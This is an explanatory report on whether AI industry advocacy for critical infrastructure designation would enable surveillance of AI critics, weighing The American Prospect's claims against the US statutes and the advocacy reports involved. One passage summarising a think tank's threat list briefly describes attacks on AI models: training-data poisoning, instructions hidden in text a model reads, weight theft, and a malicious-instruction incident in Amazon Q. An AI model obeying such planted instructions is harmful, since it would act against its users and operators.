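# The American Prospect's report that AI industry groups sought wider surveillance of critics

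## What did The American Prospect report in November 2026?

On 20 November 2026 The American Prospect, a progressive American magazine on politics and policy, published *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* by Daniel Boguslaw (2026). Boguslaw wrote that AI industry groups had spent months pushing the US government to recognize artificial intelligence as critical infrastructure, and that this status would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information on US citizens. Citing unnamed sources, he added that its main use would be the surveillance of people who criticize AI.

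US law defines "critical infrastructure" as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government groups them into sectors, of which there were 16 in August 2026. "Designation" is the government's formal recognition of an industry as one of these sectors. A presidential memorandum (White House, 2024) sets out the current arrangements and treats protection as a responsibility that government shares with the companies that own and run the facilities.

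The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates this work. CISA warns companies of threats and helps them defend themselves, but it does not investigate crimes or arrest anyone. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates crimes, makes arrests, and gathers intelligence on domestic terrorism. Boguslaw's article refers to "federal law enforcement agencies", which describes the FBI and some parts of Homeland Security but not CISA.

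The companies at issue are frontier labs and data center operators. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models, and data centers house the computers that train and run them. Some opponents of these companies object to AI itself, and others object to data centers being built near their homes.

### The reporter and his earlier work

Boguslaw is a freelance investigative reporter covering national security and domestic surveillance, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine that has also published him. He runs a newsletter called Deeper States. His staff page at The Intercept lists earlier jobs at The New Republic and the Prospect, and he was once a researcher at the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on the federal government.

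Boguslaw had published several articles on related subjects before the November one. For WIRED, he reviewed more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, which are state or local offices where police and federal agencies pool intelligence. He found warnings about a new threat category, "anti-tech extremism". *Private Intelligence Firms Are Selling Dossiers on AI and Data Center Critics*, published in August 2026, covered similar intelligence work by private companies. *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, published a month later, drew on job postings and interviews with senior security officials at the company. For Reason, Boguslaw used documents to report that the FBI was looking for AI tools to flag Americans before they act.

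This record makes it plausible that Boguslaw has sources with direct knowledge, since he has obtained internal government papers before and has got security officials at a frontier lab to talk to him. He also has a settled view of the agencies involved. In *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'* (2026), an October interview about the WIRED article, he told Chris Hedges that even before the attacks of September 11, 2001 the FBI was looking for ways "to encircle American citizens exercising their right to free speech and assembly". A reporter who holds that view will tend to hear "surveillance" when an advocate asks for "information sharing". He may be right, but the evidence he offers for that interpretation matters a good deal. Readers of the WIRED and Anthropic articles could see what kind of evidence he had, but his most serious claim in the November article rests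 on the words "sources tell the *Prospect*".

### What each claim rests on

Boguslaw set out the charge in his first three paragraphs, below a headline and a one-line summary. He supported some of the claims there much better than others.

The best-supported claim is that somebody has been pushing for AI to be designated as critical infrastructure. Boguslaw linked to *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a public 20-page report that the advocacy organization Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) released in August. Its executive summary says that AI lacks formal recognition as critical infrastructure and therefore lacks coordination, information sharing and protection standards to match its importance. According to Boguslaw, ARI argues that AI has spread into almost every other sector and so has become its own category, and it wants the president to act through a national security memorandum.

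He wrote of "groups" but names only ARI in those paragraphs. In June, the American Security Project, a think tank, had asked in *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) for AI data centers to become the seventeenth sector. Two organizations, one in June and one in August, are enough to justify "groups" and "months".

The word "industry" is harder to justify. An industry group is ordinarily one that companies set up or fund to speak for them. Boguslaw wrote of "AI industry groups" in his first paragraph, but in the third he called ARI an "AI advocacy organization". CyberScoop's August news report, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, called it a "nonprofit". ARI's own announcement does not sound much like a trade association's either. In *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, Stephanie Justice wrote that the ARI report explores why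 AI should not be protected "solely by voluntary corporate measures". Companies seldom fund groups to argue that voluntary measures are not enough. ARI's funders could change this assessment, but Boguslaw did not mention them at this point.

He next claimed, without citing a document or a person, that designation would expand the exchange of "information on U.S. citizens" between AI companies and federal law enforcement. The part about expanded information sharing is easy to confirm. ARI lists information sharing among the things the sector lacks, and CyberScoop reported that designation can give companies access to "bespoke, real-time threat intelligence", along with security software and help responding to incidents, often free of charge.

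The other half, "on U.S. citizens", is an inference. Information sharing can mean passing on the internet address of a hostile server, a description of a flaw in a program, or the name and photograph of a woman whom guards saw filming the gate of a data center. Only the last of these concerns an identifiable person. The inference is reasonable, since Boguslaw's work for WIRED showed that federal agencies and fusion centers were already circulating warnings about opponents of technology. A wider channel between them and AI companies would probably carry some reports on people. Boguslaw did not say how many, or on which people.

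### The claim about critics

The article based its headline on its least supported claim. Boguslaw wrote that designation "would serve largely to step up surveillance activities on individual critics" of AI models. He attributed this to sources but gave no other information about them, including how many there were, whom they worked for, or how they knew.

Reporters have good reasons to grant anonymity, since a federal employee who describes an internal meeting can lose a job or a security clearance. But the weight of the claim depends almost entirely on who the sources are, and the sentence in the Prospect doesn't make that clear. If one of them sat in a meeting where a frontier lab asked Homeland Security for help with protesters and mentioned designation as the way to get it, that account would be strong evidence of a serious scandal. If the sources are civil liberties lawyers who expect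 the agencies to abuse a new channel, theirs would be an informed and perhaps correct opinion, but it wouldn't be evidence of what ARI or the companies want.

The claim is also about the future, because AI did not have the status when Boguslaw wrote and nobody could have observed what the status was mostly used for. His sources could have been reporting what the advocates intend or predicting what the agencies would do. Those are accusations against different people, and Boguslaw did not specify which one his sources were making.

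The word "largely" also needs support from a comparison with everything else that designation brings, because a status can lead to some surveillance of critics without existing mainly for that purpose. CyberScoop's reporter asked named sources what designation brings, and none of them mentioned critics. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, said it marks an industry as part of a function that the US population and economy depend on. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, talked about making other sectors more resilient as they come to rely on AI. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the ARI report, said that AI infrastructure was very vulnerable to physical and cyber attacks.

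This counts against the claim, though only a little. CyberScoop covers computer security, so the conversation was bound to be about attacks on computers, and an advocate who did hope to have protesters watched would be unlikely to tell a journalist. The August interviews do establish that designation has other uses, which people with experience of the system take seriously. Anyone who says that surveillance would outweigh those uses needs evidence, such as a memo, an email, notes of a meeting, or a witness willing to be named. Boguslaw offered none of these in the passage where he made the claim.

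### The supporting points

Boguslaw wrote that the push for designation came "amid growing mistrust" of frontier labs and data centers. He gave no figures for this in his opening, and the photograph above it shows activists protesting Anthropic's stock market debut outside the Nasdaq building in New York on 19 November, the day before publication. There is little doubt that the mistrust exists, but he also made the stronger claim that the critics of AI models include a majority of the country, "based on the midterm election results".

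That is his own inference, and not a good one. Voters in a midterm election choose among candidates who differ on prices, immigration, war and much else, and he cited no poll or ballot measure that would separate AI from those issues. The aside also uses the word "critic" too broadly. Police or a security department might actually watch a person who organizes against a data center, but no agency could individually track the many millions who voted for candidates with doubts about AI. The rest of the argument would be no weaker without the aside.

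He was more careful with an opposing argument. He cited a Washington Sun story that traced recent software outages in aviation and banking to hasty patches for security flaws that AI had found. He conceded that the outages might "superficially" support the idea that data centers need the highest level of protection. "Superficially" is fair, because protecting a data center from physical attack would not have prevented a bad patch.

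But if banks and airlines cause outages by rushing to fix thousands of flaws, it would help them to know which flaws attackers are using. CISA routinely shares that kind of information, and doing so doesn't identify protesters. The outages, which Boguslaw raised and set aside, therefore show a use for information sharing that has nothing to do with critics, which makes the word "largely" harder to defend.

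He also wrote that designation would place AI in the same national security apparatus as dams, nuclear facilities and hospitals. The comparison is accurate, since each belongs to one of the 16 sectors, but it is a little selective. The sectors also include commercial facilities such as hotels, stadiums and shopping malls, and information technology has been listed for years, so being listed does not by itself make an industry comparable to nuclear power.

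### How the wording changes

The American Prospect worded its accusation in five ways, counting the description it supplies to search engines. The accusation in the headline differs from the one in the first paragraph.

| Where | Who acts | What they seek, or what would follow | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | "AI" | Seeks "Government-Sanctioned Spying" | "Dissenters" |
| Standfirst | "Lobbyists" | Push for designation "so the industry can expand funding and surveillance" | Nobody specified |
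| Search description | "AI industry groups" | Push to expand the exchange of information | "U.S. citizens" |
| First paragraph | "AI industry groups" | Push for a designation that would expand the exchange of information | "U.S. citizens" |
| Second paragraph | Unnamed sources | Predict that designation would serve largely to step up surveillance | "Individual critics of AI models" |

The most important change is from effect to purpose. In the first paragraph, the groups want designation, which would lead to a wider exchange of information. ARI could accept all but the last few words of that sentence. The search description leaves out designation and has the groups pushing for the exchange of information on citizens. In the headline, the industry "seeks" spying. An explanation of how designation works is enough to show that it would have a certain effect, but showing that someone seeks that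 effect takes evidence of what they want, and the only such evidence in the opening is whatever the unnamed sources know.

The headline and the first paragraph also describe different activities. Suppose a security guard at a data center reports a suspicious van to the police, and the report reaches the FBI with the driver's name on it. That is an exchange of information on a US citizen, so it would make the first paragraph true, but few people would call it spying on dissenters. The headline would be true only if someone systematically collected information on people because they oppose AI, and the government approved.

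The standfirst uses the word "funding", but the first two paragraphs do not. The word has some basis in the free federal services that CyberScoop described, although services are not the same as money. "Lobbyists" has less basis. ARI published a report and one of its authors gave a public interview, while lobbying usually means approaching officials privately, which the opening does not describe. Editors often write the headline and standfirst, so these two lines may not be Boguslaw's own, but they are what most people will have seen.

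### Replies and follow-up

By early December 2026, it appears that the magazine had not issued a correction, ARI had not replied publicly, and no other newsroom had confirmed the account from its own sources. Only two weeks had passed, so this is weak evidence for or against the account. The report's opening paragraphs contain no response from the organizations Boguslaw accused, but reporters usually put such responses further down.

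The existing independent coverage is older or concerns his other work. CyberScoop's August report confirms that there is a push for designation. The interview with Hedges and an episode of the podcast Unruly Subjects both discuss the WIRED article. They lend some support to the view that police and federal agencies have begun to treat hostility to technology as a threat, but they don't address why anyone wants AI designated.

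Anthropic did not respond when The American Prospect asked for comment in September on its article about the company's monitoring of activists. In the opening of the November article, Anthropic's name appears only in the photo caption, and Boguslaw does not identify it or any other AI company as one of those asking for designation.

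## What would critical infrastructure status change for AI companies?

Boguslaw's accusation assumes that designation would expand information sharing between AI companies and federal law enforcement. The companies can already send almost anything, and no major law on sharing threat information requires a company to belong to a recognized AI sector. Designation would mainly change which officials work with the companies, how often they meet, and how much the agencies send back. It might also legally require the companies to report cyberattacks, although large ones may have to anyway.

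### The definition and the four-part test

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, and the definition is now in section 5195c of title 42 of the US Code. It covers vital systems and assets, "physical or virtual", which presumably includes software and the trained parameters of an AI model as well as buildings. It doesn't list industries or specify how severe a loss must be to count as "debilitating", so officials have broad discretion over what qualifies.

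Officials have defined critical infrastructure broadly. According to Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an essay from early 2024, CISA's profile of the chemical sector includes makers of perfume and vehicle paint, while the commercial facilities sector includes office buildings and casinos. The essay says the sectors are this broad because officials built the system after 2001 to collect and pass on warnings rather than to regulate, and broad coverage suited that purpose.

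This history partly supports Boguslaw. The system exists to exchange information, so an industry that asks to join is asking for more of that exchange. But casinos also have the status, and people don't take that as evidence that they wanted help monitoring opponents of gambling.

The test for adding a sector is newer. In the defense authorization act for 2021, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to review the list of sectors and recommend additions. CISA responded with a framework, which Americans for Responsible Innovation applies to AI in its August report. A candidate has to meet four conditions:

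1. Its facilities and networks belong together because they serve the same broad purposes for the economy, the government or the public.
2. Its disruption would do the kind of debilitating harm that the statutory definition describes.
3. Existing regulation, policy and governance do not adequately manage the risks across the sector.
4. It would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation brings.

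AI's supporters will probably have most trouble with the third condition, because part of the industry already belongs to one of the existing sectors. Mercatus placed data centers in the information technology sector. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, wrote in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that data center operators and advanced technology firms lack "a natural home" in the traditional scheme. Both can be right, because a data center in the information technology sector can still fit badly there if it serves hospitals, banks and power companies at once.

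None of the four conditions concerns privacy or speech. An official could apply the test faithfully and never consider the harm that Boguslaw describes.

### How a president adds a sector

A president can add a sector without a vote in Congress. Under the official process, the secretary of homeland security reviews the sectors and makes a recommendation. The president then decides, and assigns the new sector a federal agency, called a "sector risk management agency", to work with it on its risks. CISA's test is advisory, so a president could designate an industry that fails it.

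The government could also take a shorter route and add AI to an existing sector, as a branch of information technology. The homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, did this for election systems in January 2017, when he made them a subsector of government facilities through a public statement. Matt Hayden, the former DHS official, told CyberScoop that he expects the government to cover frontier models one day, through either a new sector or existing ones such as information technology.

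Choosing the lead agency is likely to be harder than writing the memorandum. ARI wants CISA, but Hayden predicted a turf war because the Commerce and Treasury departments have had larger roles in AI policy under President Trump. He had seen one over space systems, whose advocates also wanted their own sector. Cloud computing companies have made a similar case. Hayden said the documents are very hard to finish because "everyone in the government has to agree" on the primary agency. Months of advocacy for AI therefore don't mean that designation is close.

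It is less certain which presidential document now governs these arrangements. The 2024 memorandum, known as NSM-22, confirmed the 16 sectors and their lead agencies. It also provides for the council where those agencies settle overlapping responsibilities, according to CISA's *Federal Senior Leadership Council Charter* (2024). In March 2025 Trump ordered a review of critical infrastructure policy that named NSM-22 among the documents to revise, rescind or replace. He does not appear to have revoked it since. The government still had 16 sectors in August 2026, but this is weak evidence that NSM-22 remains in force, because the list goes back to a 2013 directive and would probably survive a new memorandum. The answer makes little difference to AI companies, since a president could add a sector in whatever document came next.

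### What follows from designation

The most certain change is that the AI sector would get a lead federal agency. By statute, that agency assesses the sector's risks, supports it during incidents, and helps pass information on physical and cyber threats to DHS and other federal departments. The inclusion of physical threats is important for Boguslaw's argument because it means the agency's job covers more than computer security.

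ARI's choice of CISA would make the change smaller than it sounds. CISA already leads eight sectors, including information technology, so a data center operator could move to a new sector and keep the same lead agency. The FBI leads none of the 16 sectors. CISA is also in a weak position. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency had been absent from public discussion of the administration's new AI task force. Michael Daniel, who heads an association of companies that share threat intelligence, said that CISA was issuing fewer alerts because it had less staff and funding.

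Designation alone would not let the lead agency impose security rules. ARI separately asks Congress to give the executive branch power to set security baselines for AI infrastructure, which it would hardly need to do if designation already granted that power.

Critical infrastructure status could require AI companies to report cyber incidents under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Once CISA's final rule takes effect, companies in the critical infrastructure sectors must report a substantial cyber incident to the agency within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026, but it is unclear whether it met that date.

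Designation may have little effect on which AI companies must report under CIRCIA. As Mercatus pointed out, the act applies to entities in a sector "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21", the 2013 directive. That directive includes information technology, so large AI companies may have to report whether or not AI gets its own sector. A company that belonged only to a new seventeenth sector could argue that the act doesn't cover it, because the directive doesn't list that sector. CIRCIA reports describe intrusions into computers, so a demonstration at the gate of a data center would not qualify.

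Companies would notice the free services first. CyberScoop listed help keeping operations running during an emergency and access to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a system federal agencies use to monitor their networks. Companies in a critical infrastructure sector can also get threat briefings, and DHS can sponsor security clearances so that some of their employees can receive classified ones. The benefits would vary in practice. Kolasky, the former CISA official, said the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

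Most of this information would go from the government to the companies, so Boguslaw's concern has some substance. Threat briefings can cover Chinese hacking groups, but an AI company that regularly received them would also be more likely to get the warnings about "anti-tech extremism" that he described in WIRED. The company could then learn about a named activist from the police without collecting any information itself.

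Many sectors also have an information sharing and analysis center, a private body through which member companies exchange warnings. The information technology industry has had one for more than two decades. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a separate AI center led by DHS, and did not make it conditional on a critical infrastructure designation.

### ANCHOR-CI

On 1 July 2026 DHS introduced the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), a set of advisory councils where companies and officials discuss threats in private. It replaced the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS had set up in March 2006, according to DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, abolished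 CIPAC in March 2025. Some industries responded by sharing less with the government. The oil and gas industry stopped passing on its cyber working group's findings, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the national security think tank FDD.

CIPAC organized companies by sector. ANCHOR-CI keeps the sector councils and adds cross-sector councils, councils for industries that span several sectors, and regional councils. Industries used to pick their own representatives, but now the director of CISA approves every member and can appoint others. Smart Cities Dive reported that DHS set up ANCHOR-CI for two years and can renew it without limit.

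AI companies would not need a designation to take part. Hayden told CyberScoop that the CISA director can add individual companies to existing sectors. A former CISA official named AI threats as a possible subject for a cross-sector council in the CyberScoop opinion article *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*. CISA could therefore include a frontier lab in meetings with federal agents as early as next month.

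The plan includes those agents. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quoted the founding notice, in which DHS lists "cybersecurity, law enforcement, intelligence, national security" officials among the participants and "reviewing the current threat environment" among their tasks. The notice exempts the councils from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires the government to announce and open the meetings of its outside advisers. The former CISA official cautioned that the exemption does not cover the Freedom of Information Act, so a member of the public can still request the councils' records, though this is hard to do without knowing that a meeting took place. Murray noted that the notice also omits many of the CIPAC charter's rules on membership lists, ethics and recordkeeping, but she expected later bylaws to include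 them.

ANCHOR-CI comes closest of anything in this section to the channel in Boguslaw's article, because someone could bring up a protest group in a closed meeting that includes both companies and law enforcement. That possibility is a reason to scrutinize the councils now, whether or not AI is designated critical infrastructure, but it is not evidence that any council has discussed critics.

Reports conflict on whether ANCHOR-CI keeps the legal protections companies had under CIPAC. FDD's brief says it does, while Smart Cities Dive reported that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections. They may be referring to different protections, since the exemption from open-meeting rules clearly survived and the complaints Smart Cities Dive quoted were about legal exposure. Protection from lawsuits would have to come from an act of Congress.

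### The 2015 information-sharing act

That act is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. People in the field call it "CISA 2015", so it is easy to confuse with the agency. Senator Gary Peters has accused Senator Rand Paul of mixing up the two, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Under the 2015 act, any company, whether or not it belongs to a critical infrastructure sector, may share "cyber threat indicators" with the federal government or other companies, even if other laws would otherwise prohibit it. An indicator is information that describes or identifies a cybersecurity threat, such as a sample of malicious code or the address of a server that controls it. The act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action "on or through an information system" that may harm the security of that system or its data, and excludes any action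 that the First Amendment protects. An argument against building a data center does not meet this definition, because it does not endanger the security of an information system and the First Amendment protects it.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it and remove any information that it knows at the time is about a specific person and that is not directly related to the threat. It may use software for the check. The company can therefore leave in an email address that a hacker used to send malicious files, but should normally remove the names of the employees who received them.

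A company that shares cybersecurity information gets protection from lawsuits over the sharing, including antitrust claims. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* also lists an exemption from public records requests and a rule that sharing does not waive legal privileges. When a company shares with the government, it generally has to use the system DHS runs to be protected from lawsuits. DHS then relays the information to other departments, including the Justice Department, which oversees the FBI. The agencies may use it for cybersecurity and a short list of other purposes, such as preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm.

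The act was still in force in early December 2026. Congress has kept it going with short renewals since it expired on 30 September 2025, and the latest runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend it again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants the law to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His objection concerns content moderation, not the monitoring of protesters.

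When the act lapses, sharing information carries more legal risk but remains lawful. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) advised that companies could keep sharing information after the act expired, but that new exchanges would not have its protections. Practitioners disagree on how much this mattered. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. Denis Calderone, a security executive quoted in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026), said that some organizations stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned.

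The act may not cover distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer terms-of-service agreement, and a rival who sends millions of questions through ordinary accounts may have done no more than that. Designating AI companies as critical infrastructure would not change this, because only Congress can change the act's definition. Daniel wanted Congress to add definitions for activities such as distillation attacks.

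### Protected critical infrastructure information

The older Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 also covers physical threats. It lets a company voluntarily give DHS information about the security of critical infrastructure and ask for it to be treated as "protected critical infrastructure information". This must be information that isn't ordinarily public, and it can concern a weakness in a facility, a past attack or a threatened one. CISA runs the program and decides whether a submission qualifies.

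If a submission qualifies for protection, the government may not release it in response to a public records request, and neither may a state or local agency that receives a copy. Nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit if the company submitted it in good faith. Officials may still use it to investigate or prosecute a crime. The law has no expiry date, so unlike the 2015 act, it does not depend on renewal.

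It also has no rule like the 2015 act's on removing personal details. A company that reports a threat to its data center can name the person it suspects, and if CISA accepts the report, that person cannot get the report through a public records request. Critics of designation have more reason to worry about this program than about the 2015 act, but it is also already open to AI companies. The 2002 law uses the PATRIOT Act's definition rather than the list of sectors. The operator of a large data center has a good case that its facility meets that definition, though designation would make the case easier.

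### Channels that AI companies can already use

The administration built the newest channel with AI companies in mind. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that directed the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse for software flaws "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". The order lists the two groups separately, and AI companies could take part without becoming critical infrastructure operators.

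The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that it had begun to receive and rank software flaws from several industries. The national cyber director did not identify the AI developers involved, according to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Gold Eagle handles software flaws and their patches, so it has no obvious use for information about critics.

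| Channel | Who runs it | What passes through it | Can AI companies use it without designation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator sharing under the 2015 act | DHS | Technical signs of cyberattacks | Yes, like any company |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | CISA | Non-public information on weaknesses, attacks and threats | Yes, if the facility meets the statutory definition |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury and other agencies | Software flaws and patches | Yes |
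| ANCHOR-CI councils | CISA | Discussion of threats, advice to government | Yes, if the CISA director approves |
| Information technology sharing center | Its member companies | Warnings between companies | Yes, as members |
| InfraGard | FBI, with private members | Briefings and reports on threats to infrastructure | Yes, through employees whom the FBI has vetted |
| An ordinary tip | FBI, local police, fusion centers | Anything | Yes, like anyone else |

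The last row weakens Boguslaw's argument most. A company that wants the FBI to know about a critic can call the FBI. The call gets no special protection from lawsuits, but a company seldom needs any to pass on something a person has published.

### Three items, before and after designation

Suppose a frontier lab rents a data center in a rural county. In one week, its security staff find the internet address from which someone broke into the lab's network, an online threat to burn down the substation that powers the data center, and a post urging residents to attend a zoning hearing on the data center's expansion.

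The internet address an intruder used to break into an AI lab is a clear example of a cyber threat indicator. The lab can send it to DHS, which relays it to the FBI and other agencies, and can share it with rival labs without fear of an antitrust suit. The address might belong to a family whose home router the intruder hijacked, but the lab may still include it because it relates directly to the break-in. The lab should remove the name of any customer who had nothing to do with the attack. Critical infrastructure designation would add a lead agency whose job includes warning other AI companies, and could improve the lab's chances of hearing about the next hostile address before an attack. If the lab had to report the break-in under CIRCIA, it would probably be because the lab is in the information technology sector.

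**The threat to the substation** falls outside the 2015 act even though it appeared online, because arson is not an attack on or through an information system. Anyone who sees the threat can call the local police or the FBI. The utility that owns the substation is already part of the energy sector, which has the Department of Energy as its lead agency and its own information-sharing center. The utility can also send CISA a protected report on how vulnerable the substation is. If the person had typed the threat into the lab's chatbot, the lab would probably report it under an exception in federal privacy law that lets communications providers disclose messages to the government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

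So a warning can reach federal officials today even though AI is not a designated sector. It is more likely to fail to get back to the lab, which depends on the substation but doesn't own it. Designation would help by giving officials a list of AI companies to warn and a regular contact at each. People who oppose the data center have no reason to object to this use, since the man's arson threat is not criticism that deserves protection.

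**The zoning post** falls under none of the special laws. It is not a cyber threat indicator, because it threatens no information system and the First Amendment protects it. It should not qualify as protected critical infrastructure information either, because the author made it public. A protected report could in principle include the company's private notes on the author, but only if CISA accepted that the notes concerned the facility's security.

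But the lab's security staff can already email the post to a sheriff, a fusion center or an FBI agent, and the sharing laws don't prohibit it. Constitutional and police rules determine what the recipients may keep and act on, and designation would not change those rules.

Designation would give AI companies more official channels for reporting their critics. Today a security manager who wants officials to care about a zoning campaign may have to find a sympathetic one. After designation, the manager could go to a lead agency with a duty to gather information on physical threats, and to a sector council that law enforcement attends. The manager could also describe the campaign as opposition to critical infrastructure. Data center operators can already get some of this through the information technology sector, so the change would be one of degree. It would also depend heavily on whether the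 officials who received such reports wanted them or deleted them.

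## Who wants AI designated as critical infrastructure, and why?

Most people who have publicly asked for AI to be designated critical infrastructure work at think tanks and advocacy groups. A telecommunications trade association has supported a narrower designation for data centers. The advocates' reports and testimony do not quote a frontier lab asking for the status, so "AI industry groups" describes them poorly. The advocates mainly argue that foreign states are already attacking AI facilities and that much of the economy depends on a few models. One think tank also listed protesters as a physical threat, but it was not ARI, the only group Boguslaw named in his opening.

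### How ARI defines the AI sector

Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote *The Invisible Backbone* for Americans for Responsible Innovation, define the AI sector as everything whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. They divide it into four parts and give each a nickname:

- **Brains:** AI models, the software for evaluating and aligning them, and their weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model.
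- **Brawn:** data centers and the hardware in them.
- **Building blocks:** chip design, chip factories and their suppliers.
- **Benefit delivery:** the platforms through which customers use AI.

Kelly and Maksimov keep power and communications in their own sectors, but they count such infrastructure as part of the AI sector if it is built specifically for AI computing or if AI computing can't run without it. Their examples include power plants on the same site as AI data centers and the cables that connect those data centers.

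The exception matters to people who live nearby. A family that objects to a gas plant behind its house may have no opinion about AI, but if the plant exists to power a data center, it would be opposing part of a critical infrastructure sector.

*Securing the Stack* (2026), the June report from the other think tank, the American Security Project, proposes a much narrower designation. It would cover only AI data centers above a size threshold taken from an executive order on data center permitting.

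### The threats ARI lists

ARI describes four kinds of attack on AI itself. In the first, an attacker corrupts a model by planting bad examples in its training data or hiding instructions in text the model will read. The damage is hard to notice because a model's answers vary anyway and a corrupted one can seem to work normally.

An attacker can also steal a model's weights, or copy its abilities through distillation. A hostile government can disrupt the chip supply, for example by restricting mineral exports or shipping materials with slight impurities that ruin a production run. A spy near a data center can measure its sound or power use to work out secrets such as encryption keys.

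Attackers can also disrupt AI indirectly, through data centers' power supply and internet connections. Large electrical transformers can take months or years to replace, and Kelly and Maksimov warn that a single armed attacker could damage some of the substations that house them. Internet traffic from many data centers passes through a small number of exchange points, so an attack on one could cut off several data centers at once.

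They argue that AI should be treated as one sector because a few companies build the models that thousands of products depend on, so a flaw in one model can spread to all of them. Their example is from July 2025, when someone slipped malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. The compromised version had 964,000 installations, and the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

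### Are critics among the threats?

In *The Invisible Backbone*, Kelly and Maksimov say AI companies need protection from foreign states, criminal hackers, insiders and commercial competitors. The report does not mention protesters, activists or critics of AI, and anyone who cites it as a request to monitor dissenters is misreading it.

We can't tell from the omission what ARI wants, and the report defines a threat so loosely that others could apply the term too broadly. Under its definition, a threat is an actor that has the intent and capability to cause harm, can find a weakness, and can inflict consequences. The actor doesn't have to be foreign, and the harm doesn't have to be illegal. A lawful campaign that delays a data center by a year costs the owner a lot of money, and a careless analyst could call that harm.

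The American Security Project does mention critics in its section on physical threats, which says that "protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives" at equipment outside data centers and that intelligence agencies have warned of worse to come. It adds that Americans are more likely than foreign agents to physically attack data centers in the United States.

Its source for the sentence about explosives is Boguslaw's own WIRED article on "anti-tech extremism". An advocate thus used his reporting on how agencies describe opponents of technology as evidence for giving AI companies more federal protection. The sentence also treats people who attack equipment with explosives as protesters. Civil libertarians worry about this confusion because it gives an agency that accepts it a reason to watch peaceful groups.

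So Boguslaw's charge has a better source than the one he linked to in his opening. But the supporting passage is only a couple of sentences in a report mostly about electricity, water and foreign hackers, and the report does not recommend monitoring protesters. It does object that companies rarely tell the authorities about physical intrusions because no law requires it. A rule requiring companies to report intrusions would produce reports about people, most of them presumably trespassers. Neither think tank proposed a safeguard to keep lawful protest out of such reports.

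### Why AI would qualify when space did not

CISA has proposed testing two other industries against its four conditions: space systems and the bioeconomy, which covers biotechnology and related businesses. President Biden added neither to the list in 2024. According to ARI, officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not "make sense", and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough.

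Kelly and Maksimov argue that AI passes the test these two failed, because its risks are unlike those of any other industry and because, unlike space, it has no existing regulators able to oversee it.

The claim about unusual risks is fairly convincing, because an AI model, unlike a dam, can be copied by asking it questions. The comparison with space is much weaker. The officials' stated objection was that space runs through many other sectors, and Kelly and Maksimov show over several pages that AI does too.

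Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the think tank FDD, answered the same objection when arguing for space to be designated. He told a House subcommittee in April that an industry's entanglement with other sectors is "precisely why" it needs a designation. That's a reasonable position, but ARI can't use it to distinguish AI from space, because both would qualify under Montgomery's reasoning and neither would under the officials'.

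### What ARI asks the government to do

Most of ARI's recommendations describe what a presidential memorandum designating AI would set in motion, and a few need Congress.

| Recommendation | Who would act | What AI companies would get or have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Designate AI as a sector | President | Report cyber incidents under the 2022 act |
| Assign a lead agency | President | Deal with one main agency, which ARI wants to be CISA |
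| Add AI to the national risk plan | Lead agency and DHS | Have their risks reported to the president every two years |
| Write security and resilience standards | Lead agency, with companies | Help write them |
| Bring AI companies together with sectors they depend on | Lead agency | Meet power and communications companies |
| Identify "systemically important entities" | Lead agency | Get priority for federal help if their failure would do the most damage |
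| Produce intelligence estimates on risks to AI | Intelligence agencies | Receive them, where the law permits |
| Coordinate financing, emergency powers and permits | Lead agency | Build faster |
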